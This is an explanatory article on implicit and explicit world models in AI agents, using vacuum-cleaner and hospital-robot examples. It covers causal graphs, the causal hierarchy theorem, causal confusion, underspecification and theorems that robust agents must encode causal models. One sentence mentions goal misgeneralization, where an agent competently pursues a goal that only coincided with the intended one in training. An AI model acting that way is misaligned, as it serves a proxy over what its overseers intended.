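# Distribution shift as a test of implicit and explicit world models in AI agents

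## World models, causal structure and distribution shift

An agent is a system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, based on what it observes. A world model is information from which one can predict what state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. For example, it could be used to predict that a vacuum cleaner driving forward from the doorway will hit the sofa. Most agents now learn their behaviour through training. The training distribution is the range of situations the training data is drawn from, together with how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the situations the agent meets later, as when a vacuum cleaner trained in bare-floored flats is used in a house full of rugs.

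An agent can do well in familiar conditions because it has learned causal structure: which variables influence which, and how. Knowing this makes it possible to predict the effect of changing one of them. An agent can also do well by relying on surface regularities, patterns that predict well in the training data but may not hold once the process behind the data changes. Until that process changes, both give much the same predictions. This is the basis for the claim examined here, that behaviour under distribution shift is the main test of what an agent has learned. A related question is whether it matters if the agent's model is a separate component or part of the network that picks its actions.

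### Craik and Brooks

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. For example, an engineer translates a bridge into symbols, reasons with them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, without having to build it and send a train across. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. He also thought that every such model must break down somewhere because it is an analogy.

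The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots made of many parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no central system. The robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise his position as the view that the world is its own best model. They think the later success of agents without an explicit model has largely supported him, although they also see growing evidence that such agents learn a model implicitly. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's remark that critics often took him to advocate "absolutely no representation".

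The argument continues in a new form. In April 2026, Mint reported on companies building world models as standalone products, such as Google's Project Genie, which generates interactive scenes from a prompt. The article cites OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's view that training a large language model already amounts to "learning a world model", and computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's reply that language models are "wordsmiths in the dark".

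### State, policy and regret

The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the vacuum cleaner, that includes its battery charge, its position and the positions of the chairs. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to infer the rest of the state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps its observations and goal to an action. For example, a policy might send the vacuum cleaner to its dock when the battery is below 20%.

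The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent uses trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of reward. A world model in this setting is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), and Richens and colleagues require its error to stay below a fixed bound.

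Regret measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy in the same situation. It is the expected value of U, the quantity the agent should maximise, under the best policy π* minus the expected value of U under the agent's policy π. If the best policy would finish the floor on 90 evenings out of 100 and the agent's policy finishes it on 72, the regret is 0.18. Richens and colleagues use a proportional version, a failure rate δ, where the agent reaches its goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. In the example above, δ is 0.2.

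Many current agents contain a large language model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. In this construction, the actions are model calls and tool calls, and the observations are what those calls return.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Take three variables: whether the vacuum cleaner is on a rug (R), whether its camera image is dark (D), and whether its motor labours (L). Rugs tend to be dark, and rugs drag on the brushes, so arrows run from R to D and from R to L. No arrow joins D and L. Each variable has its own mechanism, meaning the probabilities of its values given its direct causes, and the probability of a whole situation is the product of the mechanisms:

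P(R, D, L) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(L | R)

Suppose rugs cover 30% of the floor, 90% of the rug area and 10% of the bare area look dark, and the motor labours only on rugs. Dark rug then makes up 27% of the floor, and dark bare area makes up 7%. The motor labours on 27/34 of the dark area, or about 79%, so a dark image predicts a labouring motor well.

An intervention changes one part of a process from outside and leaves its other mechanisms as they were. Suppose the owner stains the boards and dyes the rugs until the whole floor is dark, written do(D = dark). Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the rule for calculating the result, which is to drop the factor for the fixed variable and keep the others. That leaves P(R) × P(L | R), so the motor labours on 30% of the dark floor. An agent with the rule "dark means drag" would still predict 79%.

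A soft intervention replaces one mechanism with another instead of fixing a variable's value. For example, somebody might replace the dark rugs with pale ones, so that only 20% of the rug area looks dark. In the causal version of the model, only P(D | R) changes. In a model that stores how much of the floor is dark and how much of the dark floor is rug, both numbers change, the first from 34% to 13% and the second from 79% to 46%.

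*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) generalizes this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. If so, an agent with a causal model has to adapt only the parts that changed, whereas a model that factorizes the same distribution non-causally has to be retuned as a whole, as *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out. The hypothesis is empirical, and real changes may well affect many mechanisms at once.

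### Three things called "world model"

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, rightly complains that the literature uses "world model" inconsistently. Some researchers use it to mean a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a hypothetical vacuum cleaner whose control network represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically linear, can read such a quantity from the network's internal activity. The network has learned that model only if no equally simple function could read the quantity from the raw input. They deliberately exclude the effects of actions.

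In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a predictor of the next state given an action. An agent can represent its current state without having such a predictor. For example, it can know where it is on a floor plan without knowing where moving forward would take it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats state estimation and state transition as successive operations of one system.

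In the most demanding usage, a world model is a causal model, which can also be used to answer questions about changes from outside. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) requires a model that infers variables from observations, together with a transition or intervention model over those variables. Oh reproduces computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which shows what a causal model adds. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" requires only associations. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about an intervention. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question, which concerns what would have happened otherwise.

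A next-state predictor can handle some distribution shifts. If somebody moves a chair, the state changes but P(s′ | s, a) stays the same, so an accurate predictor can start from the new state. If somebody fits new wheels to a robot, P(s′ | s, a) changes. The old predictor is then wrong, and unless it represents the mechanisms separately, nothing in it identifies which part to replace.

Below, "world model" means a next-state predictor unless otherwise noted. Researchers working on language-model agents sometimes use the term even more loosely. Upreti and colleagues, for example, use it for the whole maintained record of the task, the environment, the tools and the agent's own limits.

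### Where the model sits, and what it has captured

An explicit world model is a separate component that one can query or use for planning. An implicit world model exists only as information encoded in a policy or a predictor, with no component built to hold it. Some models of each kind capture causal structure and others capture only surface regularities, although people often assume that a separate module for predicting the world must represent it correctly.

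A chess program whose designers gave it the rules has an explicit model with the right structure. The rules give the correct next position for any legal move, even from positions no one has ever played.

An explicit model can also be badly wrong. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Anyone can query the table, but it contains nothing about how the game works. If someone adds an extra piece to the board by hand, no entry applies. Trained systems show milder versions of this problem. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing explicit world models, reports that planning success fell sharply for most models even after mild visual changes. Changing the background colour does not alter how objects move, so if a model fails after such a change, its predictions depend partly on appearance. The fault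 may be in how the model infers the state from the image, while the part that predicts transitions still works.

The usual example of an implicit model with something like the right structure is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predictions changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. Richens and Everitt say this is much like a causal model. The fourth combination is the vacuum cleaner whose network learned "dark means drag" from a few hundred homes, and which has no separate model component and no representation of rugs.

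These are ends of a scale, and a single agent may model the mechanics of furniture correctly but not those of carpets. The errors are dangerous in practice because they can look convincing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a model without causal structure may generate plausible futures and still fail as a basis for control.

### Kinds of distribution shift

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the initial state, how states produce observations, how the policy's choices become actions, how the next state follows, and the reward. A coarser classification is enough here.

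| What changes | Example | Can one write it as an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New wallpaper; cleaning starts in a different room | Yes, on the variables for appearance or starting state |
| Dynamics | Thick carpet replaces wood; a worn wheel pulls to the left | Yes, by swapping the mechanism that produces the next state |
| Goals | The owner now wants quiet more than speed | Not on the environment, whose mechanisms stay as they were |
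| The whole environment | The machine goes to work in a warehouse with ramps and forklifts | Only for the variables that both places share |

Success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under the others. When Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmarks and ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, and no method was best in every case. They also distinguish these changes from a mismatch that arises while the environment stays the same. An agent that learned from recordings may steer into parts of the house that the recordings hardly cover. It has then left its training distribution, but if it fails there, the cause may be a lack of data about those parts.

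A change of goal is a special case because a correct next-state predictor remains correct. Oh explains that the agent can reuse the model with a new reward, while a policy learned for the old reward alone may need retraining from scratch.

Many changes to an agent's environment can be described as interventions. Richens and Everitt list moving objects in an image, adding noise to the inputs, and altering the initial conditions or the transition rule. An intervention can also affect a variable that the agent never observes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The treatment affects the diseases, but the doctor observes only signs and medical histories. Interventions can describe changes of any size, because mixing them, each with some probability, can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables.

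Shifts are hard to describe as interventions when the set of variables is not fixed. A causal graph for flats has no node for forklifts, and do() can act only on nodes in the graph. Selection effects are also hard to describe this way. Suppose the training data came only from owners who agreed to upload their floor plans, and those owners are tidier than most. The homes the machine works in once sold will differ from those it learned in, even though nobody has altered anything inside any home and the mechanisms there are the same. Representing this requires adding a variable for whether a home got into the data and holding it at "yes".

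A completely new environment usually combines several of these changes. If the vacuum cleaner fails in the warehouse, the failure alone does not show whether its model of floors was wrong or whether it had no information about forklifts.

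## Why good results in familiar conditions can hide missing causal structure

A hypothetical delivery robot in a hospital has to slow down wherever the floor is wet, which it is half the time. The robot has two clues. One is a warning sign, which cleaners put out on 95% of wet floors and 5% of dry ones, so it is right 95% of the time. The other is the robot's own moisture sensor, which is right 90% of the time. Given the state of the floor, the sign and the sensor go wrong independently of each other. The robot scores a point for each stretch of corridor it takes at the right speed.

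Suppose the sign is up but the sensor reads dry. Either the floor is wet and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0475, or the floor is dry and the sign is wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0225. Bayes' rule gives:

P(wet | sign up, sensor dry) = 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.68

The robot should therefore slow down. The same calculation covers the other cases:

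| Sign | Sensor | How often this happens | Chance that the floor is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Wet | 43% | 99.4% |
| Up | Dry | 7% | 68% |
| Down | Wet | 7% | 32% |
| Down | Dry | 43% | 0.6% |

In every row, the sign indicates the more likely floor condition. The best policy in training therefore follows the sign, ignores the sensor and scores 95%, with zero regret. Following the sensor would score 90%, so training discourages it. This assumes that both mistakes carry the same penalty. If speeding over a wet floor were more than about 2.1 times as bad as crawling over a dry one, the best policy would slow down whenever either clue indicated water.

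### When the signs stay up

Now the cleaners stop taking the signs down, which is the intervention do(sign = up). The floor is still wet half the time and the sensor works as before. The robot slows down everywhere and is right 50% of the time, while a policy that follows the sensor would still be right 90% of the time, so the robot's regret rises from 0 to 0.4. The more cautious policy, which slows down for either clue, also slows down everywhere.

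Before deployment, engineers usually run a held-out test, scoring the robot on data they set aside from training. Those data come from the training distribution, where the sign is right 95% of the time, so the robot would score about 95%. Even a million more test runs would only make that figure more precise. Next-token accuracy, a common score for language models, can mislead in the same way.

A better analysis of the same data wouldn't help either. A second hospital could have cleaners who mop wherever they find a sign. Signs are up half the time, 95% of the floors with a sign get wet, and 5% of the others do. Every combination of sign, floor and sensor reading is exactly as common as in the first hospital, but the sign now affects the floor instead of the floor affecting the sign. If signs are left up permanently in the second hospital, the floor is wet 95% of the time, and following the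 sign remains the best policy. The right response to permanent signs therefore differs between the two hospitals, but no test on these three variables can tell the hospitals apart without an intervention.

To stop relying on the sign, the robot would need to know that wet floors cause signs and that this link is now broken. It could notice the break without ever checking a floor. The sign and the sensor disagreed 14% of the time in training, but now they disagree half the time. In training, the chance of finding the sign up in ten independent checks in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. A change in the sign's mechanism would be enough to explain these readings, while a permanently wet floor would explain them only if the sensor had also broken. However, training did not reward the robot for working any of this out.

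### The causal hierarchy theorem

The pair of hospitals illustrates a general result that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* using structural causal models. Such a model has background variables with a probability distribution and, for each observed variable, a function that computes its value from the background variables and other observed variables. A complete model determines the answers to questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

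Informally, their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any such model, knowing every answer at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model with the same answers at the lower level also has the same answers at the higher one. The theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The proof covers models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops.

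*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also includes the result that, for every model, some other model fits all the same observations but makes a different prediction about at least one intervention. Observations may still determine the effects of some interventions.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how a mechanism can have no effect on the observed data. Two hidden fair coins determine whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers. In the first model, one coin decides the treatment and the other decides recovery, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if they get the treatment while the first coin is tails and the second is heads. That last condition never occurs naturally, because patients get the treatment only when the coins match.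 Both models produce all four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often. But if a doctor treats everyone, half the patients recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

An observed association can even be the opposite of the causal effect. In another of their examples, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug helps people with natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that, in this population, appears only in people with that resistance.

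Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem because, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, observations combined with assumptions about the causal graph can often determine what an intervention does. For example, anyone who knows that wet floors cause signs can calculate from the old data that, if the signs are kept up, a dry sensor reading means a 10% chance of a wet floor. The theorem also leaves open how far apart the competing answers are.

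*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of models with n variables in which all the observational answers can be described in a fixed length, but describing the interventional answers takes a number of bits that grows with n². Even unlimited observational data do not close this gap, although these are worst-case families. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) treats a finite, deterministic version of the problem and quantifies how much more than observation is needed to resolve it.

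The problem also affects explicit world models. Suppose a shop's staff usually press "expedite" for orders that are already packed, and the log does not record packing. A next-state predictor trained on the log will learn that expedited orders leave quickly. An agent that plans with this predictor will press the button for unpacked orders, which must still be packed before they can leave. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) analyses cases like this, where a hidden variable influences both the recorded action and the outcome. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, it proves a lower bound on the squared error of even the best possible observational predictor under intervention. The bound depends on how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome and on how much that variable's average, given the action, changes when the agent intervenes. More logs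 of the same kind don't lower it. When several components feed into each other, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes between them.

### Causal confusion: when extra input makes a policy worse

The hospital robot fails because somebody changed its surroundings, but an agent that learns by imitation can cause the shift itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies behavioural cloning, where a network learns from recordings to predict an expert's actions. It gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably indicates that the driver is braking. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes. Because the network has learned to brake only when the light is on, it never starts braking.

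*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) tested whether extra information can make an imitation learner perform worse, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In each case, networks with the same architecture learned from the same demonstrations, but one version also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but the version with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it scored fewer points despite having the lower held-out error.

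de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the game GTA V. There, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). On the road, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The numbers of collisions varied a lot, and the comparison doesn't separate past actions from the rest of the history. Causal confusion is therefore a plausible explanation of this result, but the controlled experiments are better evidence for it.

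The researchers used interventions to work out which inputs the agent should ignore. They trained a single network to act under every possible choice of inputs to ignore, which gives 2ⁿ candidates for n inputs. They then either ran candidates in the environment and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagreed. On the Hopper task, which uses a simulated one-legged robot, running candidates recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes, while a standard alternative needed about 1,500. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also relies on a representation that keeps causes and irrelevant variables apart, and it did worse when the researchers deliberately mixed them.

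Later work looked for less demanding remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that copy the previous action, using a method that needs no access to the environment during training. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the researchers supply the missing causal knowledge by telling the method which variable is misleading. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead rely on being able to choose a system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to two small control systems.

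Reinforcement learning has a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

### Underspecification: when the data cannot choose

In the hospital example, the wrong policy scores higher in training, but in other cases the two policies score equally well. Suppose the moisture sensor is also right 95% of the time. Following the sign and following the sensor then both score 95%, and no policy can do better. Which one the robot learns may depend on its random initial weights. Once the signs stay up, a robot that follows the sensor is still right 95% of the time, while one that follows the sign is right 50% of the time.

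D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failures, as in the original hospital example, where the most accurate predictor has to use the misleading clue.

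The main image experiment in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" used 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed used in training. Average accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard score did not reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted images. The variation between copies also depended on the type of change. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for altered brightness and 0.2 points for photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

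A medical system that detects diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Ten copies performed alike on images from the camera types used in training, but their accuracy varied more on a camera type that none of them had seen. Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that its small size did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

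These systems are classifiers and don't choose actions, but D'Amour and colleagues also give an example that is closer to a world model. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, and also if β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days. The early curves are identical, but under the model's equations about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. The model is explicit and, in the simulation, has exactly the right causal structure, but the early data don't determine its parameters.

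Retraining a model with several seeds is an easy way to look for underspecification. If the copies behave differently under some change of conditions, the training data do not determine that behaviour. Matching behaviour is less informative, because in the original hospital example every well-trained copy would follow the sign.

### Learning about causes by watching others

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) argues that statistical data alone cannot answer questions about interventions. A system trained only to predict recorded data, such as a language model before any further training, may still learn to reason about causes, mainly because recorded data can include the results of interventions. For example, a chemistry paper reports what happened when somebody mixed two substances, which is experimental evidence even for a reader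 who didn't perform the experiment.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An expert intervenes on each variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to make one variable as large as possible. The learner trains by imitating recordings of the expert. In every training graph, D has no direct or indirect influence on E. In the test graphs, D is the main influence on E, or lies on the path to E from the best variable to intervene on, and the learner must run its own experiments.

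The learner achieved nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. Observing the test system without intervening was not enough. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any episode, the learner also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen tested together.

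This result depends on several conditions:

- The recordings include interventions and their results, on a variety of causal structures.
- The learner can intervene for itself at test time.
- The learner's copy of the expert's experiments still works on new structures, and it can use results unlike those in the recordings.

The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because both the recordings and the learner's own experiments provide information about interventions. The learner acquires a procedure for discovering causal structure. To learn the same way, the hospital robot would need to be able to move signs itself, and its recordings would have to show technicians in many buildings moving signs and then checking the floors, not just people driving past signs.

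The five-variable environment also differs from the brake-light case because its expert experiments according to a fixed routine, so no hidden fact influences which intervention it chooses. This is rarely true of recordings of people at work. Lampinen and colleagues agree that confounding, where a hidden cause affects both the action and the result, remains a problem for passive learners, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies. The graphs they tested were also small and had no loops.

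Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, a learner shown images of objects had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned much more readily when it was also trained to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment. When the rewarded object always stood out in all three properties, the explanations determined which property the learner relied on later. Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. After four worked examples in which only two of the properties ever mattered, it could handle cases where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the first two properties, so this shows what the model could do with a carefully chosen prompt.

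Song and Cai apply a similar idea to language-model agents that coordinate several services. Their system treats each recorded action as an intervention and looks for a response elsewhere that recurs with a consistent direction and delay. They prove that the probability of missing a real causal link falls exponentially with the number of trials. For example, if there are ten links, each trial has a 10% chance of including the relevant action, and the system detects half of the responses, their formula guarantees a 95% chance of finding all ten links with 106 trials per link. The guarantee does not cover false links. Repetition helps to rule out coincidences, but a hidden cause that both prompts an action and produces the apparent response can also create a recurring pattern.

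## What has been proved about robust agents and world models

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what an agent can learn from observation alone. It doesn't settle whether an agent needs a causal model to act well, because choosing a good action may take much less information than answering every causal question. Several researchers have therefore started with an agent that performs well over a wide range of tasks and worked out what information any such agent must have. Such results are sometimes called selection theorems.

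### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything, such as a thermostat, that keeps a system in a desired condition. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treat this assignment of actions to states as the regulator's model of the system.

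The theorem is weak because the assignment can be trivial. Suppose a water tank stays at the right level as long as a valve is closed. A regulator that always keeps the valve closed performs perfectly, but it takes the same action in every state, so its "model" contains no information about the tank. John Wentworth made this objection in 2021. A more useful theorem has to assume a level of performance that such a policy couldn't reach.

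### Coping with every shift

Richens and Everitt start with an agent that copes with a large set of distribution shifts. The environment consists of finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, linked by a causal graph that includes all common causes. The agent observes some of these variables and makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not the variables themselves. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but driving a car doesn't, because steering changes what happens next.

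The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables. The rule may fix the value, add a constant to it, or swap "yes" and "no". This restriction avoids assuming the causal graph in advance. In a hospital where warning signs depend on wet floors, for example, an intervention that made wet floors depend on the signs would create a loop. The theorems also cover mixtures of interventions, each applied with some probability, and shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs.

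The agent is told exactly which shift has occurred but must work out the resulting probabilities itself. Knowing the shift makes its task easier than it would be in practice. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so any knowledge needed for announced shifts is also needed for unannounced ones.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this setting:

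1. If the agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the payoff.
2. If its regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the largest possible error in each probability grows in proportion to δ.
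3. Conversely, a correct causal model is enough to calculate the best policy after any of these shifts, and a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small regret.

An approximate causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts. This result assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed policy would work for every shift. The first two theorems hold only for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require an exact coincidence in the numbers. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff fluctuates without changing its average, so it would never affect the best decision.

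The model has to include variables that influence the payoff, even if the agent never observes them. It can leave out variables that don't affect the payoff, so a robot that only has to judge whether a corridor is safe doesn't need to model the colour of the walls.

### Reading the model from the agent's guesses

The proof uses the agent's decisions to measure the environment. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether the cleaners mopped a corridor last night. Let X = 1 if they mopped, with P(X = 1) = 0.8. The agent has no other information about that night, so it should guess "mopped".

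An experimenter who doesn't know the 0.8 can intervene. With probability 1 − p, the experimenter stops the cleaners from mopping, which is do(X = 0). With probability p, the experimenter leaves them alone. The agent knows p. The chance that the corridor was mopped is now 0.8p, so the best guess is "mopped" if 0.8p is above 0.5 and "not mopped" if it is below. The agent switches at p = 0.625. At that point the two guesses are equally good, so P(X = 1) × p = 1/2, and the experimenter can calculate:

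P(X = 1) = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8

The same method can measure the effect of X on a second variable. Let Y be whether the floor is wet in the morning, and suppose the agent now earns its point for guessing Y instead of X. The floor is wet with probability 0.9 after mopping and 0.3 otherwise. The experimenter sets X, or leaves it alone, and then forces Y to the opposite of the agent's usual guess with probability 1 − p.

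| What happens to X | Usual guess | Value forced on Y | Guess switches at | Calculated P(wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 1) | Wet | Dry | p = 0.556 | 0.90 |
| do(X = 0) | Dry | Wet | p = 0.714 | 0.30 |
| Left alone | Wet | Dry | p = 0.641 | 0.78 |

Setting X changes the probability of a wet floor by 0.6, so X influences Y. Because the graph has no loops, Y can't also influence X. The last row gives 0.3 + 0.6 × P(X = 1) = 0.78, so the probability of mopping, P(X = 1), is again 0.8. The experimenter has recovered this figure even though the agent no longer earns anything for guessing about mopping. The full proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way, one variable at a time.

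An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the first example, an agent with regret of at most 0.05 can switch anywhere between p = 0.594 and p = 0.656, so the experimenter's answer will lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the maximum regret to 0.1 roughly doubles the possible error, and the answer can then be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89.

This uncertainty may hide weak causal links. If mopping only raised the chance of a wet floor from 0.78 to 0.80, the experimenter couldn't reliably detect the effect through an agent with a regret of 0.05. However, the method includes an arrow only if the error bounds establish it, so it doesn't add false ones.

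Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. The probabilities, payoffs and direction of the arrow between the variables were random. The simulated agent chose at random between its two options whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the options before the shift, the method still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the arrow's direction.

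This is good evidence that the extraction method tolerates imperfect agents. The researchers calculated the simulated agent's decisions from the true probabilities and then added the errors, so the result isn't evidence that training produces causal models.

The theorems limit what training can achieve. If an agent copes with all these shifts, the information that determines the causal model must have come from a source such as its training data, built-in assumptions, or new data collected after the shift. The two hospitals with opposite causal links between signs and floors had identical records, so no training method that uses only those records can produce a robot that responds correctly to permanent signs in both. Richens and Everitt therefore describe adapting to new conditions as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

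New data can help even when they don't include the right answers. If the wet floors cause the signs, drying out the building will also reduce the number of signs, but if the signs cause the wet floors, it won't. A robot that knows the building was dried out could tell the two cases apart by counting signs, without checking any floors.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Here the agent's actions do affect the environment, which is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, at least two actions, and no fixed reward. The agent observes the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

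A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then clean it, then return to the dock", and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer, in which case its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest alternative. The agent's failure rate, the proportional version of regret, is at most δ for every goal up to depth n.

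The researchers prove that the policy of any such agent determines an approximate model of the transition probabilities. They extract it with either-or goals. Suppose a vacuum cleaner that drives forward from a doorway gets over the raised sill with probability 0.7. The experimenter offers it two ways to succeed:

- Beep first, then make ten attempts at the sill and get over it at most k times.
- Flash a light first, then make ten attempts and get over it more than k times.

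The vacuum cleaner's first action commits it to one of these. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so it should flash its light. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it should beep. The switch at seven out of ten suggests a probability of about 0.7. A vacuum cleaner with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at six, seven or eight.

Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for returning to the doorway and driving forward and another for the required outcome. The opening beep or flash adds one more, so ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. Longer goals allow more attempts and therefore a more precise measurement. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the value extracted from the policy, the theorem guarantees, for n above 1:

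|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if δ = 0 and at most 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Even a very unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For example, with δ = 0.99 and n = 10,001, the error is again at most 0.07.

Richens and colleagues also state that for small δ and large n, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. This is consistent with the formula, which for δ = 0 shrinks only as 1/√n, because the formula is a loose upper limit that has to hold for every δ and n. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its average.

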